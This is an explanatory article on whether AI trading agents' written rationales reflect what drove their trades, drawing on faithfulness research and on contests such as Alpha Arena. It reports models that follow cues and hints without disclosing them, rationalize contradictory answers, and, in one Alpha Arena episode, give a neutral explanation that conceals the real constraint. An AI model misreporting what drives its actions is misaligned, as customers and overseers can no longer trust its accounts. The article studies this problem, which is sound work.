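# Do AI trading agents' stated reasons match what drives their trades?

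## What a trading agent writes down and what would make its reasons true

An AI trading agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, reads information about markets and decides what to buy or sell. Computers have placed orders for decades, but older systems turned prices and other numbers into a signal without giving a reason. Most agents built on language models attach a short reason, called a rationale, to each decision, such as that the company's earnings beat expectations or that the price had fallen too far. Customers read rationales when they decide whether to let an agent keep trading, and developers read them to look for faults. A rationale may not name what drove the decision, though both groups assume it does. Careful reading can't settle this, because a sentence about earnings looks the same whether or not earnings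 affected the trade.

### From inputs to a filled order

A trading agent's decision starts with the information it can read. Robinhood, a US brokerage, lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts, where the agents can read positions, balances, past orders and watchlists, according to its *Agentic Trading overview*. As they work, agents can fetch more with the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, including live quotes for up to 20 stocks at a time and the price the customer paid for each holding. News and commentary come from the web or from paid data services. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* sets the terms for employees who tested the company's own agent before its release. Under those terms, the agent's memory draws on the account, the holdings and earlier conversations, and it influences what the agent does later.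 Whatever the model learned about a company during training is also an input, though it appears on no list.

Next the model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its answer. It then gives its decision and rationale, sometimes with a stated confidence such as "70 percent". The order comes next and specifies a stock, a side (buy or sell), a quantity, and perhaps a price limit. The fill is the trade that results, which may be smaller than the order or at a different price.

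Some systems put more steps between the rationale and the trade. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among several agents modelled on the staff of a trading firm. Four analysts write reports, a bullish and a bearish researcher debate them, and a trader decides what to do and writes the rationale. A risk team then debates the plan from three standpoints, and a fund manager adjusts and approves it. The executed order may therefore differ from the one the trader explained, in which case comparing the rationale with the executed order would match a reason to the wrong order. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, found such a difference in an experiment on 51 stocks. The agents gave rationales for their holdings in stocks that move together, but a separate layer of risk controls reduced those holdings.

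Customers usually see the end of this sequence and little of the beginning. When Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents in May, it promised a notification for every trade, a live activity feed, a profit-and-loss figure and, where appropriate, a preview of the order. It did not promise written reasons, so a customer who wants them has to look in the conversation with the agent. Depending on the product, that conversation may show the chain of thought in full, in summary or not at all. The brokerage can hold much more. In its employee test, Robinhood logged prompts, outputs, memory and actions. It also warned testers that automated trades might go through before they saw the quotes and market data a person would normally see first. Research systems and public contests tend to disclose more. Xiao and colleagues printed the full log of one trading day, and Alpha Arena, a contest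 in which language models trade real money, publishes the models' reasons alongside their positions.

Trading agents reached ordinary investors in 2026. Robinhood (2026) reported that by late September its customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for outside agents, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. A tool use can be a price check, so this is not a count of trades. At the same time, the company announced a built-in agent for its customers, who number roughly 29 million according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* explains that customers approve each trade unless they switch that setting off.

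Interactive Brokers, another large brokerage, loosened its rules faster. In June it required clients to approve every trade (Interactive Brokers, 2026). By October it was letting eligible clients authorize a connected AI to watch more than 75,000 securities and trade on criteria the client defines, without approval for each order (Interactive Brokers, 2026; Bulusu, 2026, *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*). Professional desks are more cautious. The traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

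A rationale's purpose depends on the approval setting. A customer who approves each trade may have little else to go on when deciding, while one who has switched approvals off reads the rationale afterwards, if at all, to find out what happened.

### Correct, consistent, faithful

A rationale can be true in three senses. It is factually correct if its claims are accurate, for example that revenue rose by 8 percent. It is consistent with the order if it supports the trade the agent made, such as giving reasons to buy when the agent bought. It is faithful if it includes the drivers of the decision and presents nothing else as a driver. A driver is anything that would change the decision if it were different, such as a news item, the price the customer once paid, or a fact the model learned in training.

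A rationale can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. In each of the invented cases below, the company's filing shows revenue up 8 percent, an analyst rates the shares a buy, and the agent submits a buy order.

| Rationale | What drove the order | Correct? | Consistent? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose only 8 percent; sell. | The analyst's rating | Yes | No | No |
| Revenue rose 12 percent; buy. | The analyst's rating | No | Yes | No |
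| Revenue fell 8 percent; sell. | The revenue figure, which the agent misread before entering the order on the wrong side | No | No | Yes |
| Revenue rose 8 percent; buy. | The analyst's rating | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent that misread the filing and then botched the order looks the worst, but it is the only one whose rationale would help a developer find the fault. The agent in the bottom row is the dangerous one, because a reader who checks its rationale against the filing and the order ticket finds nothing wrong. The rating is an omitted driver, an input that measurably affects the decision but is missing from the rationale. A reader can check correctness and consistency from the record of a single run, but faithfulness depends on what the agent would have done with different inputs, which that record doesn't contain.

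*Loyal Agents* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in a second sense, scoring how well the cited evidence supports each line of an agent's reasoning. On decisions the agents got right, the models scored 0.76 to 0.81 before training and 0.94 to 0.99 after it. These scores don't measure whether the cited evidence influenced the decision. Properly cited evidence can also be false. In one of the paper's examples, an agent approved a purchase of structured notes, a type of packaged investment, giving as its only reason that just three allocations remained that quarter. The agent cited its source properly, but the counterparty had made up the scarcity.

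### Readable reasons and tested reasons

Xiao and colleagues were optimistic about this in 2024. They argued that trading systems built on deep learning are so dense that their decisions are often indecipherable, whereas an agent built on a language model has the advantage that "its decisions are communicated in natural language". Because every decision came with its reasoning and tool use, they said, traders could understand, debug and tune the system.

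This claim has some merit, because a log of tool calls will show that an agent fetched the wrong company's quote, and a network that outputs only a number offers nothing comparable. But the evidence for explainability in *TradingAgents* was the printed log of that one day. The backtest, a simulation on market data from January to March 2024, measured cumulative return, annualized return, the Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) and maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). An agent could do equally well on all four even if its rationales misled every reader.

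The rival position is that a rationale is a claim about causes, and that somebody has to test it before anyone relies on it. Recent work has moved partway toward this. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) still holds that written reasoning lets researchers "directly observe" how agents form expectations and turn them into strategies, whereas studies of human investors must infer the reasoning from outcomes or rely on noisy surveys. But it adds that researchers must first verify that the text is not "cheap talk". *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, calls for structured decision logs behind the explanations. Such logs are useful because they establish what the agent read and what it ordered, but they do not show what it would have ordered without the analyst's rating.

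The case for testing is stronger, and it still leaves agents with a real advantage over people, though not the one claimed in 2024. Anyone who has kept an agent's inputs and still has access to the same model can rerun a decision with one news item removed, as often as the budget allows, whereas a human trader can't go back and decide again without having seen that item.

### Influence, and how many runs it takes to see it

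If an agent always gave the same answer to the same inputs, a test would need only two runs, one with the news item and one without. Agents are not that steady. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and even the most advanced ones were not reliably repeatable on identical inputs, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes. An agent may buy on one run and hold on the next with nothing changed. So the quantity to measure is a rate:

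influence of an input = (buy rate with the input) − (buy rate without it)

Everything else stays fixed. An influence of 1 means the agent always buys with the input and never without it, 0 means the input makes no difference to how often the agent buys, and a negative figure means the input makes the agent buy less often. For an agent that always trades and varies only the amount, average order size can replace the buy rate. The figure applies only to one agent in one configuration with one set of inputs. In *TrustTrade* (2026), different agents running on GPT-4o-mini often made different trades under identical market conditions, so a result for one may not hold for another.

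Suppose an agent receives a folder on a company that includes a paragraph on earnings and an analyst's buy rating. A tester runs the agent 20 times on the full folder. It buys in 18 runs, and each time its rationale cites the earnings but not the rating. The tester then removes the rating and runs the agent 20 more times, and it buys in 6. When the tester restores the rating and removes the earnings paragraph, the agent buys in 17 of 20 runs.

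The influence of the rating is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The influence of the earnings paragraph, the only thing the agent cites, is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

Twenty runs make a small sample, and each figure needs a margin of error. For a difference between two rates p₁ and p₀, measured over n₁ and n₀ independent runs, the standard error is approximately

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

The standard error is about 0.12 for the rating and 0.10 for the earnings paragraph. Two standard errors on each side give a rough range of 0.36 to 0.84 for the rating. That range is well above zero, so the rating is an omitted driver and the rationale is unfaithful.

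The range for the earnings paragraph runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, so 20 runs are too few to conclude that earnings did not matter. They may have mattered a little, or even a fair amount. To bring the standard error down to 0.025, half the size of the estimate, the tester would need roughly 350 runs in each condition. Small influences take many more runs to detect than large ones, so a modest test can show that a rationale left out a large influence, but it takes a much bigger test to show that nothing the rationale mentioned had any influence.

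Influence describes a tendency across many trades, but a customer normally asks about one trade. If the measured rates are right, the agent buys 90 times in 100 with the rating and 30 times in 100 without it, so at least 60 of those 90 purchases depended on the rating. We can't tell from these rates whether last Tuesday's purchase was one of the 60.

The test needs the 20 runs on the full folder as a control, even though the tester already knows that the agent bought. People investigate trades that happened, so the recorded run is bound to be a purchase. A tester who used it as the baseline would put the buy rate with all inputs at 1.00 instead of 0.90, and the influence of the earnings paragraph at 0.15 instead of 0.05. Single runs are even more misleading. At the rates in the example, an agent run once without the earnings paragraph has a 15 percent chance of not buying, which would look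 like proof that earnings drove the trade, but the chance is 10 percent even with nothing removed.

The control has to be a replay, a run on the same recorded inputs as the original decision. If the agent fetches live quotes instead, the price will have changed, and that may also affect the trade. The tester should also alternate unchanged and edited runs. Otherwise, if the vendor updates the model during testing, the effect of the update could be mistaken for the effect of removing the paragraph.

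## Why a model's written reasoning can differ from what decided its answer

In the worked example, the agent bought because of an analyst's rating but gave earnings as its reason. This can happen even if nobody built the model to deceive, because a model's explanation only partly matches the computation that determined its answer. The evidence below comes from exam questions, puzzles and simple choices rather than trading, but it is still relevant because trading agents run on the same kinds of model.

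### Answers that come before the reasoning

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before writing each one, it converts all the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers. The model therefore does a great deal of computation while reading a question, sometimes enough to settle the answer before it begins its written reasoning, or chain of thought. The reasoning then tends to justify the answer the model has already settled on, a pattern researchers call post-hoc rationalization.

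Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three tests of elementary science, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems.

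Lanham and colleagues also planted errors in the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, which makes 7.2 percent of the population. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, found no such option and picked 4.67 percent, so it was relying on what it had written. Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, perhaps because the larger model could often answer without it. These models are old, and the method can't distinguish false reasoning from reasoning that merely had no effect on the answer. The researchers acknowledge that reasoning with no effect may still describe the real cause.

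*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether a model's answer can be predicted before its reasoning begins. The study trained probes, which are small classifiers, on five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe predicted the final yes or no using only the model's activations just before the reasoning. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes scored 0.99 or higher when the task was to spot anachronisms or judge social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where the models gained most from reasoning.

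To test whether the activations cause the answer or only predict it, Cox and colleagues pushed them toward the opposite answer while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did, and the model sometimes changed the facts in its reasoning to fit the new answer. One model, pushed toward calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that he is a basketball player. In a reasoning model (one trained to think at length before answering), neither kind of push flipped many answers, so the evidence is strongest for small models without that training.

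*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that two small reasoning models can decide whether to call a tool before they start reasoning. Probes predicted the decision before the reasoning began with an AUC above 0.9. At the strongest settings, pushing the models' activations toward tool use flipped 21 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With it, the model noted that the tool only adjusts volume, but reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 and did so. Trading agents also place orders by calling tools, although managing a portfolio is very different from setting the volume.

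A model's early leaning towards an answer can be weak or strong. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how confident models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were in each possible answer before they reasoned. On commonsense questions, more confident models tended to write shorter reasoning that argued more for the favoured answer and less against the alternatives. A trading agent that picked up a firm opinion of a famous company in training might write one-sided rationales for the same reason, but this is conjecture.

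### Why training favours plausible reasons

Models learn to give reasons from reasons that people have written. Published notes recommending a stock cite earnings, valuation and competition, so a model learns to cite these when it recommends buying. Such text doesn't describe the model's own activations or teach the model to report them. In later training, people or other models rate the answers. They can tell whether an explanation is clear and its facts are right, but not whether the factor it names influenced the answer, so a convincing reason gets the same reward either way.

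*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a rough lookup, of the kind "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as schools teach it. The paper also argues that any readable explanation leaves something out, because a model computes along many paths at once and a written explanation follows one at a time. Better training may not remove this limit.

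Rewarding accuracy can further widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and what decided its answer. Cox and colleagues consider a model that can answer an easy question immediately, but whose reasoning contains a mistake inserted by someone else. The model can follow the mistake to a wrong answer, or ignore its reasoning and answer correctly. Most users would want the correct answer, and training would reward it, even though the written steps did not produce it.

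How a model was trained to reason affects whether it mentions what swayed its answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested models that handle both images and text, using misleading cues such as an asterisk beside one option. Models that had learned to reason by imitating worked examples almost never mentioned a cue that had swayed them, and did so no more often than models with no reasoning training. Imitation seems to teach models to write explanations without teaching them to disclose what influenced their answers. Models that had learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, mentioned such cues much more often, though they also tended to leave out subtle ones.

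### Cues that models followed and did not mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave the classic demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models picked up the pattern and often chose B even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percent. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought and argued for whichever answer was listed as B.

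Two years later, Anthropic tried a similar test on reasoning models, which developers hoped would be more open. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put a hint suggesting an answer into the prompt. The models usually gave that answer, even on questions they would otherwise have answered differently. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In the remaining cases, the hint drove the answer but went unmentioned, like the analyst's rating.

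Those percentages depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 percent of the answers the hint had swayed. According to the paper, likely reasons for the difference are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the swayed answers did not mention the hint.

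A model's stated rationale may reveal less about what influenced its answer than its chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, from 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. In 55.4 percent of cases, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer it gave the user. In 11.8 percent, it mentioned the hint in neither place. The answers therefore disclosed the hint only about a third of the time. If a brokerage app hides the chain of thought, its customers could miss influences that are mentioned only there.

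Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests like these mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. They argue that every explanation leaves something out, and a hint missing from one chain of thought might appear in the next. They sampled each question repeatedly and estimated the chance that at least one of several answers swayed by the hint would mention it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, that chance rose to nearly 90 percent with 16 samples for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 50 percent for two others. When the hint was hidden in metadata or was a black square beside an option, extra samples barely raised the chance for these models. This is plausibly because a professor's opinion is a more respectable reason to give for an answer than a black square.

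Their second argument is more interesting. They split the effect of a hint into two parts, using the probability P that the model gives the hinted answer when it has a particular question and a particular chain of thought in front of it:

direct effect = P(question with hint, original reasoning) − P(original question, original reasoning)

effect through the reasoning = P(original question, reasoning written after the hint) − P(original question, original reasoning)

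They applied this to reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, its effect through the reasoning was above zero for all three small models on all three tests. An analyst's rating might similarly lead the agent to write a more optimistic paragraph about earnings, which then leads it to buy. A rationale citing that paragraph would omit the rating but name something that contributed to the trade.

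The evidence for this objection has weaknesses. The automatic judge used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31 percent of them, so the 90 percent figure is uncertain. Some of the paper's other checks held up when Zaman and Srivastava kept only texts containing none of the hint's wording. A customer also normally gets only one rationale per trade, so it helps them little that one of sixteen might have mentioned the rating.

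### Smooth justification and visible contradiction

Planted hints are artificial and may not appear in ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested models without them. The researchers asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, using 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has contradicted itself. To exclude random slips, the researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a broader tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question.

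When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. Each argument looks reasonable on its own. In other pairs of questions, models changed a fact, such as a film's release date, to support the same answer twice.

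GPT-4o-mini did this on 13.49 percent of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04 percent, or two pairs. The last figure doesn't conflict with the 25 percent disclosure rate in Anthropic's experiment, because that rate covers only cases in which a hint had swayed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, including the many that the model got right. Their low rate means that strong biases of this one kind were rare in that model, but it doesn't measure how often the model discloses the biases it has.

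The contradictions may also arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, and those facts lead it to a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalization is more likely, partly because their probes found traces of the bias before the reasoning began, but they call this evidence preliminary. Pressure to please human raters can't be the whole cause, because the pattern also appeared in 3.25 percent of pairs for a Llama model that had received no training as an assistant, compared with 2.09 percent for a related model that had.

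Unlike in the cases above, a model's text can also fail to support its answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this inconsistent reasoning. One model wrote that a door was closer to the foreground than a refrigerator, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer to the camera. A cue had changed its answer but not its argument. The equivalent in trading would be giving reasons to sell and then placing a buy order.

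A contradiction like that shows that something outside the stated argument decided the answer, though not what it was. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system could treat it as a warning sign. A consistent justification gives no such warning, so training a model only to avoid contradicting itself might remove the warning and leave the bias.

### What a reader can still conclude

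Barez and colleagues sort the known failures by how much they leave for a reader to use.

| Failure | What happens | How to detect it | What the text is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalization | A cue settles the answer and the reasoning gives other grounds | Change the cue and see whether the answer changes | Nothing about the cause; it actively misleads |
| Silent error correction | The steps contain a mistake that the final answer does not | Read the steps for inconsistencies | The answer may be right, but the model did not get there by the steps it wrote |
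| Latent shortcut | The model uses a memorized pattern or rough method and leaves it out | Examine the model's internals | An incomplete account, useful once someone has validated it |

A model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in a later sum, has silently corrected an error. An agent that did the same with a company's debt might make a sound trade but leave a useless audit trail. The analyst's rating belongs in the top row, and a tester can remove it from the folder. A fact the model remembers from training is closer to the bottom row, and nobody can remove it by editing the inputs. The rows can overlap, though. If the rating influenced the trade by making the paragraph on earnings more optimistic, the rationale would be partly misleading and partly just incomplete.

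Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a decision unless someone has verified it. They found that 21.7 percent of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought built a method or a safety argument on the unverified assumption that the reasoning was a true account. Only 13 of the 1,000 papers concerned law or finance, and three of those made the assumption.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take the other side, with a more practical test: whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements on such matters as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave, and explain each one. Five other models then predicted the answer to a second case that differed in at most two details, once with the explanation and once without.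 The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 0.30. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37.

Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 was given a scenario in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

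To test how much of the gain comes from a model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family and by less for the other families. Self-explanations seem to contain some information that another model can't supply, but the other models' explanations had most of the same predictive value. This is roughly what one would expect if models mainly write plausible reasons.

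The two positions are compatible. Barez and colleagues show that readers can't confirm that a rationale is accurate from its text alone, and Mayne and colleagues show that rationales are informative on average, at least for simple judgements in which the model had no obvious reason to misreport. A customer who reads a hundred of an agent's rationales will probably predict its next trades better than one who reads none, but still couldn't tell which few rationales were misleading.

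### Asking for a reason can change the decision

Asking a model to explain its decision can also change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles, where one option might be a 70 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence reason, or with a short mathematical justification, and compared the results with a benchmark that always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

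Most models moved toward the benchmark when asked for a one-sentence reason, but often moved back when asked for a mathematical justification. Conversational models shifted most. The reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable, but Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the conversational models. Two open reasoning models also changed considerably when asked for mathematics. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles and did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it.

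*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) did separate them, in an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing with three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with asking for the choice alone, asking for an explanation first changed 21 to 35 percent of choices, and asking for one afterwards changed 1 to 21 percent. A request for a later explanation can affect the choice because the model reads the request before choosing. For one model, Gemma 3, all the choices that changed when it explained first moved in the same direction, so the request did more than add noise.

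Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer for the better. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 economics exam tasks and found that asking for an explanation raised the share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points. The same may not hold for trades, because a better-argued decision isn't necessarily more profitable.

Requiring an agent to give reasons may change its trades. If a firm backtests an agent without asking for rationales but asks for them in the version customers use, that version may trade differently from the one it tested. The firm should include in the backtest the same request for rationales that customers' agents will receive, with the same wording and position.

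If an agent writes its rationale before choosing a trade, the text may lead it to make a different trade than it otherwise would have. If the agent chooses first, the request for a rationale probably disturbs the trade less, but the rationale comes too late to have influenced it. The rationale might still be accurate, since the model can look back at its inputs. The order may matter less with a reasoning model, because a chain of thought comes before both the rationale and the trade. Anyone measuring the influence of a news item should hold the request for a rationale fixed.

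## Whether orders follow stated plans in live contests and simulated markets

A trading agent leaves a longer record than a model answering an exam question, with plans, forecasts, confidence scores and orders that researchers can compare. In the studies below, orders mostly follow plans, with some striking exceptions. Even when orders match the plans, the stated reasons may not be what drove the trades.

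### Plans and confidence in Alpha Arena

The best-known live record comes from Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1. In the first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade without human help. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. They traded six cryptocurrencies through perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on a price rising or falling, usually with borrowed money. The models saw prices, volumes and technical indicators, but no news.

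Every two or three minutes, each model received new data and returned an action, a short justification, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and an exit plan. The plan gave a price for taking profits, a price for cutting losses, and a condition that would void the trade. Nof1 added the justification, score, and plan while developing the prompt and found that they improved performance. So asking for reasons probably changed the trades, as it changed choices between gambles in the experiments described earlier.

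Nof1 published the details of one trade. On October 19, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 per bitcoin, with 20-fold leverage. It cited strong momentum and a price breaking out of its recent range, and reported a confidence of 0.72. It planned to take profits at $111,000, cut losses at $106,361, and abandon the trade if the RSI, a momentum gauge that runs from 0 to 100, fell below 40 on four-hour data. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, it reviewed the position 443 times and held each time, until the price reached the profit target and the position closed automatically.

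Nof1's software copied the exit plan into every later prompt, and in the one later review that Nof1 printed, Claude checked the exit condition against the data in its chain of thought. The holds suggest that a model can follow a written rule when reminded of it, but they can't show that momentum was the reason for the purchase. The justification also doesn't explain the size of the bet, about $67,000 in an account worth $10,259. Nof1's prompt encouraged fewer, larger positions and tied their size to the model's stated confidence. Those instructions probably influenced the size, but the justification mentions neither.

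Qwen routinely gave its trades the highest confidence scores and GPT-5 the lowest, a pattern that Nof1 found consistent across runs and apparently "decoupled from actual trading performance". Qwen did finish first, with $12,231, and GPT-5 last, with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. But this is weak evidence that confidence predicted performance, because Qwen also took the largest positions, and two and a half weeks of leveraged trading is too short to separate skill from luck. A better test would be whether trades a model rated 0.8 earned more than trades the same model rated 0.6.

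Some models did not follow their own plans. In trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plan and closed positions early more often than the others did. GPT-5 later expressed uncertainty about how to apply a condition it had written, "EMA20 reclaim". A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take a 0.5 percent profit at 4,477.47, which is only 0.3 percent higher. It identified the error in its chain of thought and held, although a customer who had read only the original plan would have expected it to sell.

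A model's plan and order can also agree when both rest on a misreading of the data. Early versions of the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite explicit notes. A model that mistakes a falling price for a rising one can cite upward momentum and buy. Its rationale would be wrong about the market but might still accurately describe why it bought. Nof1 also found that trivial changes to the prompt could alter the models' behaviour considerably. Prompt wording can therefore drive trades, though a model seems unlikely to cite it as a reason.

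The clearest mismatch came from a side experiment in which Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row and gave it a one-line field for its visible thinking. The model's internal reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. Because of the limit, it set a trading plan instead, gave a neutral visible explanation that didn't mention the limit, and then went back to holding. This is a single reported episode under an artificial rule, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often.

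Nof1 ran a second round, Season 1.5, from November 20 to early December 2025. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes eight models trading tokens that tracked US technology stocks under four sets of rules. Each model had $10,000 for each set of rules, and only six of the 32 accounts made money.

Under one of the four sets of rules, the models could see their rivals' balances and rankings. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades under those rules and earned 34.59 percent, while Qwen, with the same prompt, made 1,418 trades in one run. As Sina notes, the experiment can't establish that the rankings were the reason Grok traded so little. The four sets of rules ran at the same time, so comparing Grok's trading with and without the rankings would be a start. But with only one account in each condition, chance alone could produce a difference.

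Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans further experiments in which some models also receive news and company earnings, which would show how much those inputs change the models' behavior. It has published the prompts, chains of thought and orders from Season 1.5, so outsiders can already look for orders that departed from the models' stated plans.

### What agents cite, and what a delay costs

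Agents in Alpha Arena's first season had no news to cite, but those in *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had both news and prices, so it is possible to count how often they mention each. The study followed 21 models for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. Each model managed two simulated portfolios at live prices. One held 15 US stocks and cash, and the other held contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a recession or a ceasefire. Each day the model received prices, headlines and its account history, and returned a new allocation with a brief explanation.

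Yu and colleagues had another language model record whether each explanation mentioned news, past prices or the agent's existing position. News came up most often, then prices, then the position. Explanations on Polymarket referred more to news, while those for stocks referred more to price trends. From this, Yu and colleagues concluded that the Polymarket agents "rely more heavily on news signals".

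An agent's mention of a factor in its explanation is weak evidence that it relied on that factor, especially given how the researchers asked for explanations. In the stock prompt, they requested a "Brief explanation about why this allocation improves return rate", which encourages the agent to argue for its portfolio. A recent headline supports that argument better than the fact that the agent held much the same stocks last week. Yet the existing position could strongly influence the new allocation. In one account history in the paper, the allocations on October 10 and October 23 differ by no more than one percentage point for 14 of the 16 assets. The agent may have reconsidered each stock and reached the same view, or it may have started from the old numbers in its prompt and adjusted a few. Removing those numbers from the prompt would help show which happened.

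The researchers also measured what happens when decisions go stale. They recalculated each agent's returns as if it had always held the portfolio it chose k days earlier, for delays of 1 to 16 days:

Δₖ = (return using holdings chosen k days earlier) − (return using current holdings)

On Polymarket, returns fell by about 2 percent as the delay grew. For stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03 percent, while longer delays lowered them. Yu and colleagues took this as proof that the agents respond to current signals and don't trade at random.

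That is reasonable for Polymarket, but the test delays the whole decision. An agent that ignored every headline and followed prices would also lose money when its decisions were delayed, even if all its explanations cited the news. Researchers could separate the effects of news and prices by showing agents old headlines with current prices, then current headlines with old prices.

The stock result is even weaker. The formula, as printed, covers fewer days as the delay grows, and at a delay of 16 days only 18 of the 50 remain. Every model made money on stocks, so a shorter period would usually lower returns by itself. The study also left out trading costs, which inflates the returns of agents that change their portfolios often.

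Two episodes in a market on a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire come closer to showing what caused the agents' trades. On October 13, most agents switched from betting against a ceasefire to betting on one, after headlines that included President Zelensky's remark that the Gaza deal brought hope for Ukraine. The contract's price moved little, so the headlines are a more likely cause than the price. Four days later, when Zelensky visited the White House, most agents increased their bets on a ceasefire. This time they cited both diplomatic developments and a jump in the contract's price to 0.18. Either might have been enough to prompt the increase, and the agents' explanations can't show which one did.

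### Plans that predict orders in a simulated market

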